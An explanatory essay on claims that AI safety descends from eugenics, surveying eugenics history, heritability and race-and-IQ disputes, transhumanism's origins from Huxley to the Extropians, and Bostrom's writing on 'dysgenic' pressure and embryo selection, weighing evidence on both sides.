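# Eugenics and the legitimacy of AI safety: historical links, disputes and the comparison with genetics

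## What do eugenics, hereditarianism and transhumanism mean, and what is legitimacy?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some critics argue that the field descends from eugenics, the programme of improving a population's heredity by influencing who has children. They trace the link through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. They add that some of the field's leading figures have held or tolerated the belief that races differ genetically in intelligence. Defenders reply that the historical connection is weak, that an idea's origins do not show it to be false, and that most people in the field have no part in any of this. The dispute matters because governments and universities have to decide how far to rely on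 what AI safety researchers tell them. Much of it also depends on words that the two sides use differently.

### Eugenics and its forms

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. *Eugenics offended* (Wilson, 2021) describes eugenics as a set of ideas, practices, policies and laws meant to improve humanity across generations by making desirable traits more common in a population and undesirable ones less common. *The Dangerous Resurgence of “Bad Genes” Language* (Nolan and Kimball, 2024) quotes the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which calls eugenics a "scientifically inaccurate theory" about selective breeding. Wilson's definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a given scheme would work and whether any current practice counts as eugenics.

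Positive eugenics encourages people with supposedly good traits to have more children, while negative eugenics discourages or prevents people with supposedly bad traits from having any. Either kind can be coercive or voluntary, and voluntary eugenics is as old as the movement. Lakshmanan's *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism* cites the bioethicist Robert Sparrow's point that the eugenics societies of the early twentieth century were largely clubs of private citizens who urged their neighbours to reproduce "responsibly" but had no power to force anyone.

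Indiana passed the first American eugenic sterilisation law in 1907. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, allowing the state to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman it had confined to an institution as "feeble-minded". The Court has never formally overruled the decision. Historians usually estimate that American states sterilised 60,000 or more people under such laws, about a third of them in California.

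Germany went much further in much less time. The law of 14 July 1933 listed nine conditions as grounds for sterilisation, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. They included schizophrenia, hereditary epilepsy, blindness and deafness, as well as "congenital feeblemindedness" and severe alcoholism, labels vague enough to cover many people who were merely poor or troublesome. Special courts of doctors and lawyers loyal to the regime ruled on each case. They ordered about 400,000 sterilisations by the end of the war, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases (July 14, 1933)*, although the programme had largely stopped in 1939.

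Scandinavian democracies also had sterilisation laws, beginning with Denmark's in 1929. A government inquiry counted 63,000 sterilisations in Sweden between 1935 and 1975, according to *Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000), a news report in the Swedish doctors' journal Läkartidningen. Most of the operations in the first twenty years were coerced, but from the mid-1950s most patients chose to be sterilised. The total therefore includes voluntary sterilisations, though people sometimes cite it as a count of forced ones.

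### The quarrel over the word

Nobody in the current debate defends those laws, but some philosophers defend liberal eugenics, the view that parents may choose genetic traits for their children without state direction. The usual method is embryo selection, in which a couple has several embryos created by IVF and tested, then chooses among them based on the results. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu goes further and argues that parents ought to select the child they expect to have the best life. As Lakshmanan notes, he also defends their legal right not to.

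In his 2018 article *Defending Eugenics*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly argued that this should be called "eugenics", which he defined broadly as "any attempt to harness the power of reproduction" to produce people whose traits let them thrive. Walter Veit, Anomaly and four co-authors, including Peter Singer, whose ethics inspired effective altruism, took a similar position in 2021. They objected to using the word to shut down debate, and concluded that anyone who thinks prenatal testing is justifiable is a eugenicist, which makes it hard not to endorse eugenics of some kind.

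Wilson thinks Anomaly reaches the conclusion that everyone agrees with eugenics by keeping only its pleasant part in the definition. The historical movement sorted people into better and worse, and its methods included sterilisation, immigration restriction, bans on interracial marriage and the removal of children from their parents. People can favour prenatal testing for reasons unrelated to improving the human stock, such as protecting the mother's health, planning a family or even preserving a stigmatised trait. Wilson does allow that some aspects of eugenics are "perhaps even philosophically defensible".

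Lakshmanan also broadens the word "eugenics", but for the opposite purpose. Lakshmanan argues that the "new" eugenics remains worryingly close to the old because both take the able-bodied person as their ideal and treat disability as a defect to prevent, even when parents make the choice. Sparrow's historical point gives this argument some force. If many early eugenicists relied on persuasion, the absence of coercion does not by itself distinguish embryo selection from eugenics.

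Purpose seems a better test of eugenics than coercion or technique. A couple who choose an embryo to spare their child a painful disease are not trying to change a population, and Wilson's definition does not obviously cover them. A writer who recommends embryo selection to raise a nation's average intelligence is pursuing Galton's aim by voluntary means. A "dysgenic" trend is a supposed decline in a population's inherited abilities, usually attributed to less able people having more children. Worry about such a trend is also a eugenic concern, even when the person who voices it proposes no remedy.

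Transhumanism overlaps with liberal eugenics but is broader. Transhumanists hope for "posthumans", beings whose capacities far exceed those of present people, and expect to achieve this through drugs, implants, uploaded minds or artificial intelligence as well as genetic changes. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist, but a person can be a transhumanist without wanting to influence the traits of future children.

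### Heritability, and two plots of corn

Hereditarianism is the view that genes explain much of the difference in intelligence or behaviour between people. Its racial form extends this to differences between racial groups. Many psychologists accept some version of the claim about individuals, but the racial claim is separate. The most common mistake in the debate is to infer the racial claim from the individual one using a statistic called heritability.

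Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences cause. It does not measure how far genes produce the trait in any one person. The philosopher Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, illustrates this with earrings. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable even though no gene makes earrings, because whether people wore them depended on whether they had XX or XY chromosomes. The heritability must have fallen once men started wearing them, although nobody's chromosomes had changed. Block accepts a figure of 60 per cent for IQ among white Americans for the sake of argument, and cites estimates that range from under 20 per cent in infancy to about 50 per cent in adolescence.

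In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard demonstration of why such numbers cannot settle the racial question. He imagined planting two handfuls of seed from one bag of ordinary, genetically varied corn in two plots with uniform light. Every plant in one plot gets the same good nutrient solution, and every plant in the other gets the same deficient one. Because the environment does not vary within each plot, genes cause all the differences in height there, and heritability is 100 per cent. But the plants in the deficient plot grow up stunted, and the gap in average height between the plots is entirely due to the nutrients. Block adds that the stunted corn might even have had the genes for greater height, with the poor solution more than cancelling their effect. Lewontin wrote in *Herrnstein's Tricks*, a letter to the Harvard student newspaper, that even if genes caused every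 difference in IQ among white Americans, we could infer nothing from that about differences between races.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom Lewontin was criticizing, granted that heritability within groups cannot prove a genetic difference between them, but argued that higher heritability makes such a difference more probable. Block replies that this could at most guide a guess by someone who knew nothing else about the two groups, and people know a great deal about Black and white Americans. They know that the groups' environments differ and that environments can change IQ substantially. The average score of Dutch eighteen-year-olds rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, which is more than the 15-point gap then usually quoted between Black and white Americans, and far too fast for genes to explain. The same kind of guess also fails for height. Environment accounts for part of the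 variation in height within each sex, yet it would be wrong to infer that women are shorter than men because they lack food.

### The racial hereditarian case and the objections to it

Jensen opened the modern controversy in 1969 by calling it "a not unreasonable hypothesis" that genes are strongly implicated in the racial gap in IQ, as quoted in Dissent's *Race and IQ*. Rushton and Jensen gave the fullest later statement of this view in 2005. Their paper, *Thirty Years of Research on Race Differences in Cognitive Ability*, compares a "hereditarian" model, in which about half of the average difference is genetic, with a "culture-only" model, in which effectively none is. They conceded Lewontin's point that the causes of differences within groups have "no necessary implication" for the difference between groups, but claimed that ten independent lines of evidence, including brain size, transracial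 adoption, racial admixture and test scores around the world, together favour some genetic component. They also drew the political conclusion that unequal outcomes may reflect the characteristics of groups and need not be a sign of discrimination. Their article notes that in 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association agreed that IQ is substantially heritable among whites but found no support for a genetic explanation of the gap.

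Critics call work of this kind race science. Bird, Jackson and Winston (2024) make the most systematic recent attack on it in *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology*. They prefer the term "racial hereditarian research" and say they make no assumption about whether the researchers are racists. Their main charge is that these psychologists make claims about evolution and genetics without meeting the standards of either science.

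To show that natural selection made two populations differ in a trait, a biologist has to rule out random drift with a formal test, and then show how the trait affected survival and reproduction. Bird and colleagues find that hereditarian authors skip both steps and report correlations. One of them, Davide Piffer, compared countries' average IQs with their average polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up many small genetic effects to predict a trait, and it is vulnerable to what geneticists call the chopstick problem. A search for genetic variants associated with chopstick use in a mixed sample would find many that have no effect on dexterity but are more common in East Asia. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* explains that adding more and weaker variants tends to worsen this problem even as it improves prediction. In 2021, Bird formally tested for divergent selection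 on cognitive traits between African and European populations, using methods that reduce these biases, and found none.

Admixture studies test whether African Americans with more European ancestry score higher. In a 2019 paper, Jordan Lasker and colleagues used this method to attribute over 60 per cent of the gap to genes. But ancestry in the United States is correlated with wealth, schooling, neighbourhood and exposure to toxins, and the paper controlled for only one measure of social position, parental education. Bird and colleagues also object that the national IQ figures compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn, on which much of this literature depends, are based on biased sampling. One journal retracted a paper in 2020 over its use of these figures.

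*Genes, culture, and scientific racism* makes the strongest of these objections. It holds that there is no scientific evidence for substantial genetic differences in intelligence between races, and that drift is an implausible source of them if the trait depends on very many genes. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious and says more about method. It explains that populations differ in how common particular gene variants are, but a population with more score-raising variants at some places in the genome may have fewer at others, so that the averages come out equal. In its simulations, the size of the differences in variant frequency had no correlation with the size of the difference in average genetic value. Existing methods cannot reliably tell a real difference from an artefact, and they can err in either direction.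 For example, a standard correction for bias in polygenic scores removes differences in skin colour that are known to be genetic.

The racial hereditarian claim is therefore unsupported, but not refuted. Nobody has shown whether the genetic contribution to the gap is exactly zero or, if it isn't, which group it favours. Anyone who presents a genetic racial gap in intelligence as an established finding misrepresents the science.

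Hereditarians' replies to Bird and colleagues have mostly addressed other points. In *Content meta-analysis of a racial hereditarian research “bibliography” reveals minimal support*, Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues took the 268 peer-reviewed articles that the critics had listed as examples and had raters score each one against the critics' own definition. Only 23 per cent clearly fitted it, and 30 per cent were clearly unrelated. This is a fair objection to the claim that such work is widespread, and a reason not to condemn an article just because it appears on such a list, but it doesn't show whether the 23 per cent are good research.

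Woodley of Menie and co-authors also published a companion reply, which Hicks (2024) describes and attacks in *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science*. In the reply, they accuse the critics of putting politics before science, and liken blaming researchers for racist violence to blaming chemists for terrorists' bombs. The man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022 had cited hereditarian authors in his manifesto. Hicks would judge researchers by whether a reasonable scientist could have foreseen how their work would be used. Hicks also observes that even if critics are political, that does not show the work they criticize is free of politics.

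Others argue about freedom of inquiry rather than the hypothesis itself. *The Equality Paradox* (Tezuka, 2026), a pseudonymous article, takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true but argues that suppressing the research does harm, because people who assume equal average ability will see any group's success as ill-gotten. In Quillette's *Cambridge and the Stigmatisation of Intelligence Research* (2026), the psychologist Richard Haier complains that no major American psychology department appears to offer a dedicated course on intelligence. Bird and colleagues deny that they want a ban and ask for existing standards to be applied more strictly. A 2023 report by Michelle Meyer and others, which Tezuka quotes, goes further and recommends that journals not publish genetic comparisons of racial groups on sensitive traits without a compelling justification.

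### The groups in the dispute

The Extropians were a transhumanist group whose 1990s email list included several people who later wrote about the risks of AI. The rationalist community grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it is a large funder of AI safety work. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group these movements and ideas, with some others, under the acronym TESCREAL. AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and they include many of the sharpest critics of AI safety.

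AI safety now extends well beyond the Extropians, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The British government founded an institute for it in 2023, and the large AI companies employ teams of safety researchers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who came to the subject from a long academic career in machine learning, chairs an international scientific report on it backed by some thirty countries. Many people in the field have never belonged to any of the three earlier groups. Evidence about those groups therefore applies to part of the field's history and current membership, and how large a part is an empirical question.

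### Legitimacy

The usual definition of legitimacy comes from *Managing Legitimacy*, a 1995 article by the sociologist Mark Suchman. An organisation is legitimate when people generally see what it does as desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of the society around it. A research field is legitimate in this sense when people generally believe it is a proper and competent source of claims and advice. Suchman distinguished three grounds on which people grant legitimacy.

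Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. A minister gives it to AI safety researchers when their tests of a new model help the ministry do its job, or when listening to them wins votes. A professor does so when the field brings grants, posts for doctoral students and papers in good venues.

Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that an activity is right. Legislators who grant it to AI safety think its researchers have honourable aims and deserve to speak at hearings. Academics who grant it will put their names on a paper or an open letter with those researchers without embarrassment. Accusations of racism or eugenic sympathies damage this kind of legitimacy first.

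A field has cognitive legitimacy when it makes so much sense to people that they no longer question it. If AI safety had it, officials drafting a law on AI would consult safety researchers as automatically as they consult epidemiologists about a vaccine, and a university would advertise a post in AI safety without anyone having to argue that the subject exists. Suchman thought this kind of legitimacy was the hardest to win and the most durable once won.

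The three do not always go together. An official may keep using advice from people whose views on race she finds repellent, because the advice is good and nobody else can supply it, while a philosopher who has no use for the advice may refuse to share a platform with them.

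## Did transhumanism grow out of the eugenics movement?

Transhumanism has two origins. British scientists between the world wars imagined people taking charge of their own evolution, and one of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, later supplied the name. Today's organised movement dates from the late 1980s, when a few enthusiasts in California started a magazine and then an email list. Most of the earlier scientists supported some kind of eugenics, but it is harder to establish how much of their eugenic thinking the later group inherited.

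### Haldane, Bernal and Muller

The usual starting point is *Daedalus*, a short 1923 book by the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) credits it with setting off a chain of discussion about the future. He describes Haldane's forecast of a rich society in which genetics makes people taller, healthier and smarter, and fetuses grow in artificial wombs. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, co-founded the main transhumanist association, so he writes as a participant, and he leaves out the wombs' eugenic purpose. Haldane's narrator, a student living in the future, explains that a small number of superior men and women are the parents of each new generation. He says that civilisation would otherwise have collapsed because less desirable people were having more children, which is the standard dysgenic fear. Yet Haldane also mocked eugenicists in the book, picturing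 their official as part policeman, part priest and part procurer.

Haldane's politics were just as mixed. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) records that he sat on the founding council of Oxford University's eugenics society in 1913. In a 1924 essay he attacked eugenicists who opposed helping the children of the poor, and elsewhere he wrote that science justified American eugenics about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition. He spoke out against Nazi race doctrine in 1933. But as president of Britain's society of geneticists, he feared that a public protest would split the society, and in 1934 its members voted ten to five against letting its committee make one. The historian Diane Paul, whom Aylward and colleagues cite, concluded that Haldane and others on the left objected to eugenics that served the existing social order, not to eugenics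 as such.

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal foresaw colonies in space and human brains housed in machinery. He thought eugenicists might eventually make everyone healthy and long-lived but would leave the species as it was, and he wanted to alter it. Of the interwar books, Bernal's is the closest to the later interest in uploaded minds and artificial intelligence, and it depends least on breeding.

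The American geneticist H. J. Muller finished *Out of the Night* (1935) while working in Moscow. He proposed that women volunteer to bear children by artificial insemination, using sperm from men of outstanding ability and character. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) reports that Muller called eugenics a "hopelessly perverted movement" of race and class prejudice. He also believed that unequal living conditions hid real hereditary differences between individuals, so he saw equality as the first step in a eugenic programme. Britain's Left Book Club distributed the book. Muller also gave it to Stalin, and soon afterwards decided it was wise to leave for Spain.

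Four years later Muller drafted what became known as the Geneticists' Manifesto, in reply to an American news service that had asked how the world's population might be improved genetically. More than twenty scientists signed it, including Haldane and Huxley. They wrote that nobody could compare people's genetic worth until everyone had roughly equal opportunities, which required ending race prejudice and giving parents economic security. After that they wanted contraception, abortion, voluntary sterilisation and artificial insemination, with people choosing to pass on health, intelligence and fellow feeling. Lancelot Hogben also signed, although he had mocked the organised eugenics movement as a home of "ancestor worship, anti-Semitism, colour prejudice" and snobbery.

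### Julian Huxley and the Eugenics Society

Huxley was more deeply involved in organised eugenics than any of these men. He became a Fellow of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and served as vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and as president from 1959 to 1962. In *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, the historian Riskin (2026) writes that Huxley "personifies" the joining of genetics, eugenics and modern evolutionary theory.

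Huxley also campaigned for eugenics. In 1927 he and four others wrote to the country's geneticists urging them to join the Eugenics Society, which wanted their authority behind a bill to legalise sterilisation of the "mentally unfit". Parliament rejected the bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. In 1929 he and the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker planned a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but the law prevented it. According to Dunér, Huxley argued in the 1920s that society should control the individual's right to have children. By the 1930s he insisted that sterilisation must be voluntary, though he used the word loosely. A 1931 book he wrote with H. G. Wells and Wells's son suggested that people they called unteachable could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept it.

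The Eugenics Society twice invited Huxley to give its annual Galton Lecture. In the 1936 lecture he criticised the movement's class and racial bias. He said that poor people were shorter because of their environment and that most supposedly racial traits were cultural. The printed version, *Eugenics and Society*, notes that fraternal twins score more alike on intelligence tests than other siblings do, though they are no more alike genetically, and points to their more similar surroundings. But Huxley wanted equal conditions partly so that a scientific eugenics could then work on the genetic differences that remained. He expected eugenics to become part of "the religion of the future".

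His record on race was uneven. He published racist views about Black Americans in 1924. In 1935 he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon wrote *We Europeans*, which argued against the Nazis that "race" had no scientific meaning when applied to humans. A year later, in the same Galton Lecture, he said that ethnic groups might differ genetically in intelligence and temperament.

Huxley became the first director-general of UNESCO in 1946 and wrote a pamphlet on what its philosophy should be. He conceded that radical eugenic policies were politically impossible for the time being, but wanted UNESCO to study eugenics so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". UNESCO declined to adopt the pamphlet as an official document. An Aeon essay excerpted on the history site Bunk cautions against equating Huxley's vision with Nazi eugenics, since many European eugenicists preferred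 genetic counselling and family allowances to sterilisation. That distinction is fair, but the pamphlet was still eugenic. In his second Galton Lecture, in 1962, Huxley still wanted to discourage people he considered genetically inferior from having children.

### The word and the 1957 essay

Huxley first wrote the word "transhumanism" in a private note on 11 February 1951. He took it from T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, in which a character speaks of people being "transhumanised" by suffering. That April he used it in a lecture in Washington. Many writers date the word to his *Religion Without Revelation* (1927), which Dunér shows is a mistake. They probably do so because Huxley revised the book in 1957, the year his essay on transhumanism appeared.

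Others had used the word "transhumanism" or a close variant before Julian Huxley. The word "transhuman" appears in an 1814 translation of Dante. The French engineer Jean Coutrot used *transhumanisme* in 1937 for a union of different humanisms, with no reference to evolution, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used the English word in 1940. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who later became Huxley's friend, had written of the "trans-humaine" since the late 1930s. Coutrot knew Huxley's brother, the novelist Aldous, and two scholars suspect that Huxley had read Lighthall, but nobody has shown that he borrowed from either.

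The evidence suggests that Huxley meant "transhumanism" as a new name for his outlook, not as a polite word for eugenics after the Nazis had disgraced the old one. He had called that outlook "scientific humanism" and then "evolutionary humanism", and the 1951 note proposes "transhumanism" as a better label for what he saw as a religion for the future. He kept using the word "eugenics" in public and became president of the Eugenics Society two years after the essay came out. He thought eugenics was one of the practical measures his new religion would need.

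Huxley's essay *Transhumanism*, only a few pages long, argues that the universe has become conscious of itself in human beings, who are now "managing director of the biggest business of all", evolution. He says their job is to realise human possibilities as fully as they can, and that most people live far below their capacity. He wants scientists to study human nature as explorers once mapped the earth, schools to bring out children's talents, and ordinary people to learn the techniques of spiritual experience as they might learn tennis. In the best-known passage, he says that the species can transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

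Huxley does not mention eugenics, genes or heredity. He comes closest to biology when he describes an egg cell growing into a baby, and he then says that what happens to a person's mind after birth is not predetermined. A member of the Eugenics Society would have recognised one phrase, "quality of people, not mere quantity", which Huxley says we must aim at. He concludes that the world needs a policy to check population growth. In context, the phrase could simply mean better lives for fewer people. Given what else Huxley was saying in those years, he probably meant heredity as well, but someone who read only this essay would not learn that he was a eugenicist.

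### The movement that took up the name

Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. Bostrom lists More's principles as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and "spontaneous order", the last a libertarian idea that More later replaced with "open society". The institute held conferences, but its email list probably mattered more, since many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there. Bostrom took part in the list and sent it the 1996 email that became notorious in 2023.

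Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted to bring in people of all political views and make transhumanism academically respectable. The association's declaration claimed a moral right for those who wish to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities. It also called for the well-being of all sentient beings, including any artificial ones, and set no goal for a population's hereditary make-up. A 2009 revision added "reproductive choice technologies" to the things individuals should be free to use.

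Bostrom's history is the best guide to what transhumanism's founders had read, although it is evidence of what one of them knew by 2005, not of what More had read by 1988. The intellectual ancestors it names are mostly Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet, who speculated about indefinite lifespans, and John Stuart Mill. For the early twentieth century it discusses Haldane, Bernal, Bertrand Russell and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but not Galton or Muller. Julian Huxley gets a short paragraph and a quotation, which the 2005 version attributes to his 1927 book. The quotation is not in the first edition of that book, so Bostrom had probably found it second-hand.

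In the 2011 reprint of his history of transhumanism, Bostrom describes the American and Nazi eugenics programmes and writes that left-leaning progressives as well as racists worried about the gene pool. But he treats eugenics as something that happened alongside transhumanism, not as part of its history. He introduces Julian Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, but doesn't mention his involvement in the Eugenics Society.

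### People, ideas and policies

The evidence for continuity of people and institutions is weak. Huxley died in 1975, when More was a schoolboy and Bostrom a toddler, and Haldane, Bernal and Muller were already dead. Dunér has found some intermediaries. In 1965 the American writer D. S. Halacy applied Huxley's "transhuman" to the cyborg, and Timothy Leary, the advocate of LSD, co-edited a book that reprinted an essay by Huxley on improving the mind. Leary later mixed with the space and computer enthusiasts from whom the Extropians drew members. The psychologist Abraham Maslow credited Huxley with a similar word. Robert Ettinger, who started the cryonics movement for freezing the dead, wrote of "transhumanity" in 1972 but could not remember where he had found the term. These connections passed on a word and a general enthusiasm for improving people, but none involved a eugenics society becoming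 a transhumanist one.

The evidence for a link is much better when it comes to ideas. Huxley and the Extropians both saw present-day humans as an unfinished stage of evolution and wanted people to direct the next one. Bostrom himself places Ettinger in a "tradition started by Haldane and Bernal". Some specific arguments also match. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer argued that parents would feel closer to a child conceived with a chosen donor, because the child would embody their ideals, and in 2003 Bostrom suggested that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy.

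Similar ideas don't prove that one movement grew out of the other, though. Dunér warns that people who look for transhumanists in the Renaissance are likely to find similarities that mean little, and the same warning applies to people who look for eugenicists among transhumanists. The Extropians also hoped to live as software and were ready to count machines among humanity's successors, ideas that Huxley never considered. They took their expectations about AI from sources such as the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than us at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Much of the early worry about AI came from this part of transhumanism, which has the least to do with eugenics.

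The two movements differ most in policy. Nothing in the transhumanists' declaration resembles the sterilisation bill of 1931, and the Extropians distrusted central planning of any kind. There were exceptions, such as FM-2030, a futurist who helped to popularise the word "transhuman" and sometimes said that humanity should decide jointly which genetic improvements to pursue. The movements overlap on voluntary selection. By the early 1960s Muller was promoting what he called "germinal choice", in which couples would pick a sperm donor for his qualities. A couple who choose an embryo for its predicted intelligence are doing something similar with better tools.

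Historians disagree about whether Huxley connects modern transhumanism to eugenics. Alison Bashford, who wrote the main article on Huxley's transhumanism, thinks the only real difference between his project and the modern one is how each treats the individual. Paul Weindling sees him as a bridge between the old eugenics and a new one based on molecular biology. Elise Bohan, in her history of the movement, calls the supposed link between Huxley's transhumanism and the modern kind an "error". Natasha Vita-More, one of the movement's pioneers, calls it a misconception, and Max More says that Huxley never developed his view into a philosophical position.

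The evidence for a complete break is weak. As Dunér points out, Bohan relies on what More and Vita-More have said, though both have an interest in the answer, and Huxley's papers show him working on his system for decades. Bashford overstates the continuity, because individual choice is not the only thing that changed. Huxley's work also has no counterpart to the later idea of minds in machines. Dunér seems about right that Huxley helped shape a way of thinking that later transhumanists took over, but that they would probably have reached much the same ideas if he had never coined the word "transhumanism".

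Critics who use "eugenics" as a synonym for racism have to explain the interwar left. Muller condemned race prejudice and wanted to breed a better humanity, and a future president of the Eugenics Society helped to write *We Europeans*. The same people preferred persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with the defenders' claim that eugenics was a matter of state force. Diane Paul has noticed that supporters and opponents of genetic enhancement both tend to tell the history of eugenics as a story of state brutality. This suits the supporters, who can then say that they want nothing of the kind. Gebru and Torres also draw on this history in their argument against the AI safety movement.

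### Individual choice and the disability critique

Transhumanists reply that eugenics was evil because officials overrode individuals for the sake of the population, and that transhumanism reverses this by leaving adults free to decide about their own bodies and parents free to decide about their children. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ rejects both the coercion of the old programmes and their racial and class assumptions. The freedom to decide would have mattered greatly to victims of the sterilisation laws such as Carrie Buck, who would have kept her ability to have children.

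But the reply applies only to coercive eugenics. Huxley complained as early as 1926 that talk of "eugenic policemen" was a travesty of what he wanted, and Muller's donor scheme depended on volunteers. The same list of questions says that parents arguably have a moral duty to use safe and effective genetic methods to have a healthy child, though it would leave them to their own consciences except in extreme cases. Such a duty implies that some children are better to have than others, a judgement the voluntary eugenicists also made.

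Disability scholars start from that judgement. Lakshmanan's objection that the new eugenics keeps the able-bodied ideal of the old builds on earlier arguments. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued in the 1990s that parents who reject a fetus because of a test result let one trait stand for everything the child might have been. She added that much of the hardship of living with a disability comes from social arrangements that could be changed, such as those in schools and workplaces. Parents who have been told mainly about symptoms and expect little help are choosing freely only in a limited sense.

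Individual choices can also add up to a change in the population. Denmark began offering screening for Down's syndrome to every pregnant woman in 2004. Sarah Zhang reported in The Atlantic in 2020 that more than 95 per cent of those who received a diagnosis chose an abortion, and that only 18 children with the condition were born there in 2019. Nobody forced these women, but Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, a disability scholar whom Zhang interviewed, calls the result "velvet eugenics".

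Judged by their purpose, the Danish parents were not eugenicists, though the officials who designed the programme are harder to judge. The critique also has little force against an adult who takes a drug to live longer or wants to be frozen after death, which is what many Extropians cared about most. It does not lead to a ban either. Asch supported the right to abortion and asked that prospective parents hear what life is like for disabled people and their families before they decide.

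## What have writers on existential risk said about heredity and intelligence?

Writers on existential risk have discussed inherited intelligence for two reasons. In 2002 Nick Bostrom asked whether humanity might slowly evolve into a less intelligent species, and concluded that the danger was remote. Since 2009 a few people who worry about AI have asked whether genetic selection could produce people intelligent enough to deal with the risks from AI.

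### Bostrom on "dysgenic" pressures

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Under this definition, humanity could survive an existential catastrophe. Bostrom called a future in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman a "crunch", and he listed "dysgenic" pressures as one possible cause. He put the word "dysgenic" in quotation marks and discussed the topic in four short paragraphs.

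He first suggests that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people. He then says, without citing a source, that people with greater intellectual achievements seem to have fewer children in some places. If such selection continued long enough, he writes, we might become a less brainy but more fertile species, "homo philoprogenitus". The name resembles *Homo progenitivus*. The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, later president of the Eugenics Society, coined that term in 1952 for the fertile people he expected to replace users of contraception.

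Bostrom then gives three reasons for not worrying much. First, IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century (the Flynn effect), though he adds that nobody had settled whether important abilities had really improved. Second, he expects that genetic engineering will soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellect, health and long life. Third, he argues that human evolution is so slow that other developments will make the issue moot. He considers crunches of any kind much less likely than sudden extinction, and says they should not play a dominant role in our thinking.

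The best of these reasons is that evolution is slow. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues found that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling tended to have fewer children. They estimated the resulting loss at a few hundredths of an IQ point per decade, or perhaps 0.3 points if every relevant variant could be measured. Even at the higher rate, a fall of 15 points would take 500 years. The environmental gains in Dutch IQ scores were many times faster.

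Émile Torres, who once worked on existential risk and is now one of the field's fiercest critics, has cited the passage as a sign that eugenic ideas were present in the field from the start. Defenders point out that Bostrom mostly argues against the worry. The text supports both points. Bostrom raised a standard eugenic fear without questioning its premise, but he gave it little weight, recommended no policy and did not mention race. The paper lists more than twenty scenarios, including hostile aliens and the shutdown of a computer simulation we unknowingly live in, so listing a scenario does not show that he thought it likely.

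In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, worried that falling birth rates would leave too few researchers to keep technology advancing. He was concerned with the number of people rather than their genes, but he mentioned cloning or genetically engineering exceptionally able scientists as a possible remedy.

### Shulman and Bostrom on embryo selection

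Shulman and Bostrom (2014) examined one such remedy in detail in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. Carl Shulman had been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They gave an economic reason for their interest in intelligence, saying that human capital matters to people's lives, nations and scientific progress, and that choosing among IVF embryos might increase it. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

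They expected much more from iterated embryo selection, a technique that does not yet exist. A laboratory would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would repeat this cycle several times before anyone became pregnant. Each round would take months, compared with decades for an ordinary human generation. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the technique in its current form, in 2009. Robert Sparrow later discussed much the same procedure under the name "in vitro eugenics".

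Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of selecting the best one in ten embryos would raise IQ by less than 130 points. Such numbers have no clear meaning, because researchers build polygenic scores by comparing ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the small effects they find would keep adding up so far outside the normal range. Bostrom repeated the analysis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

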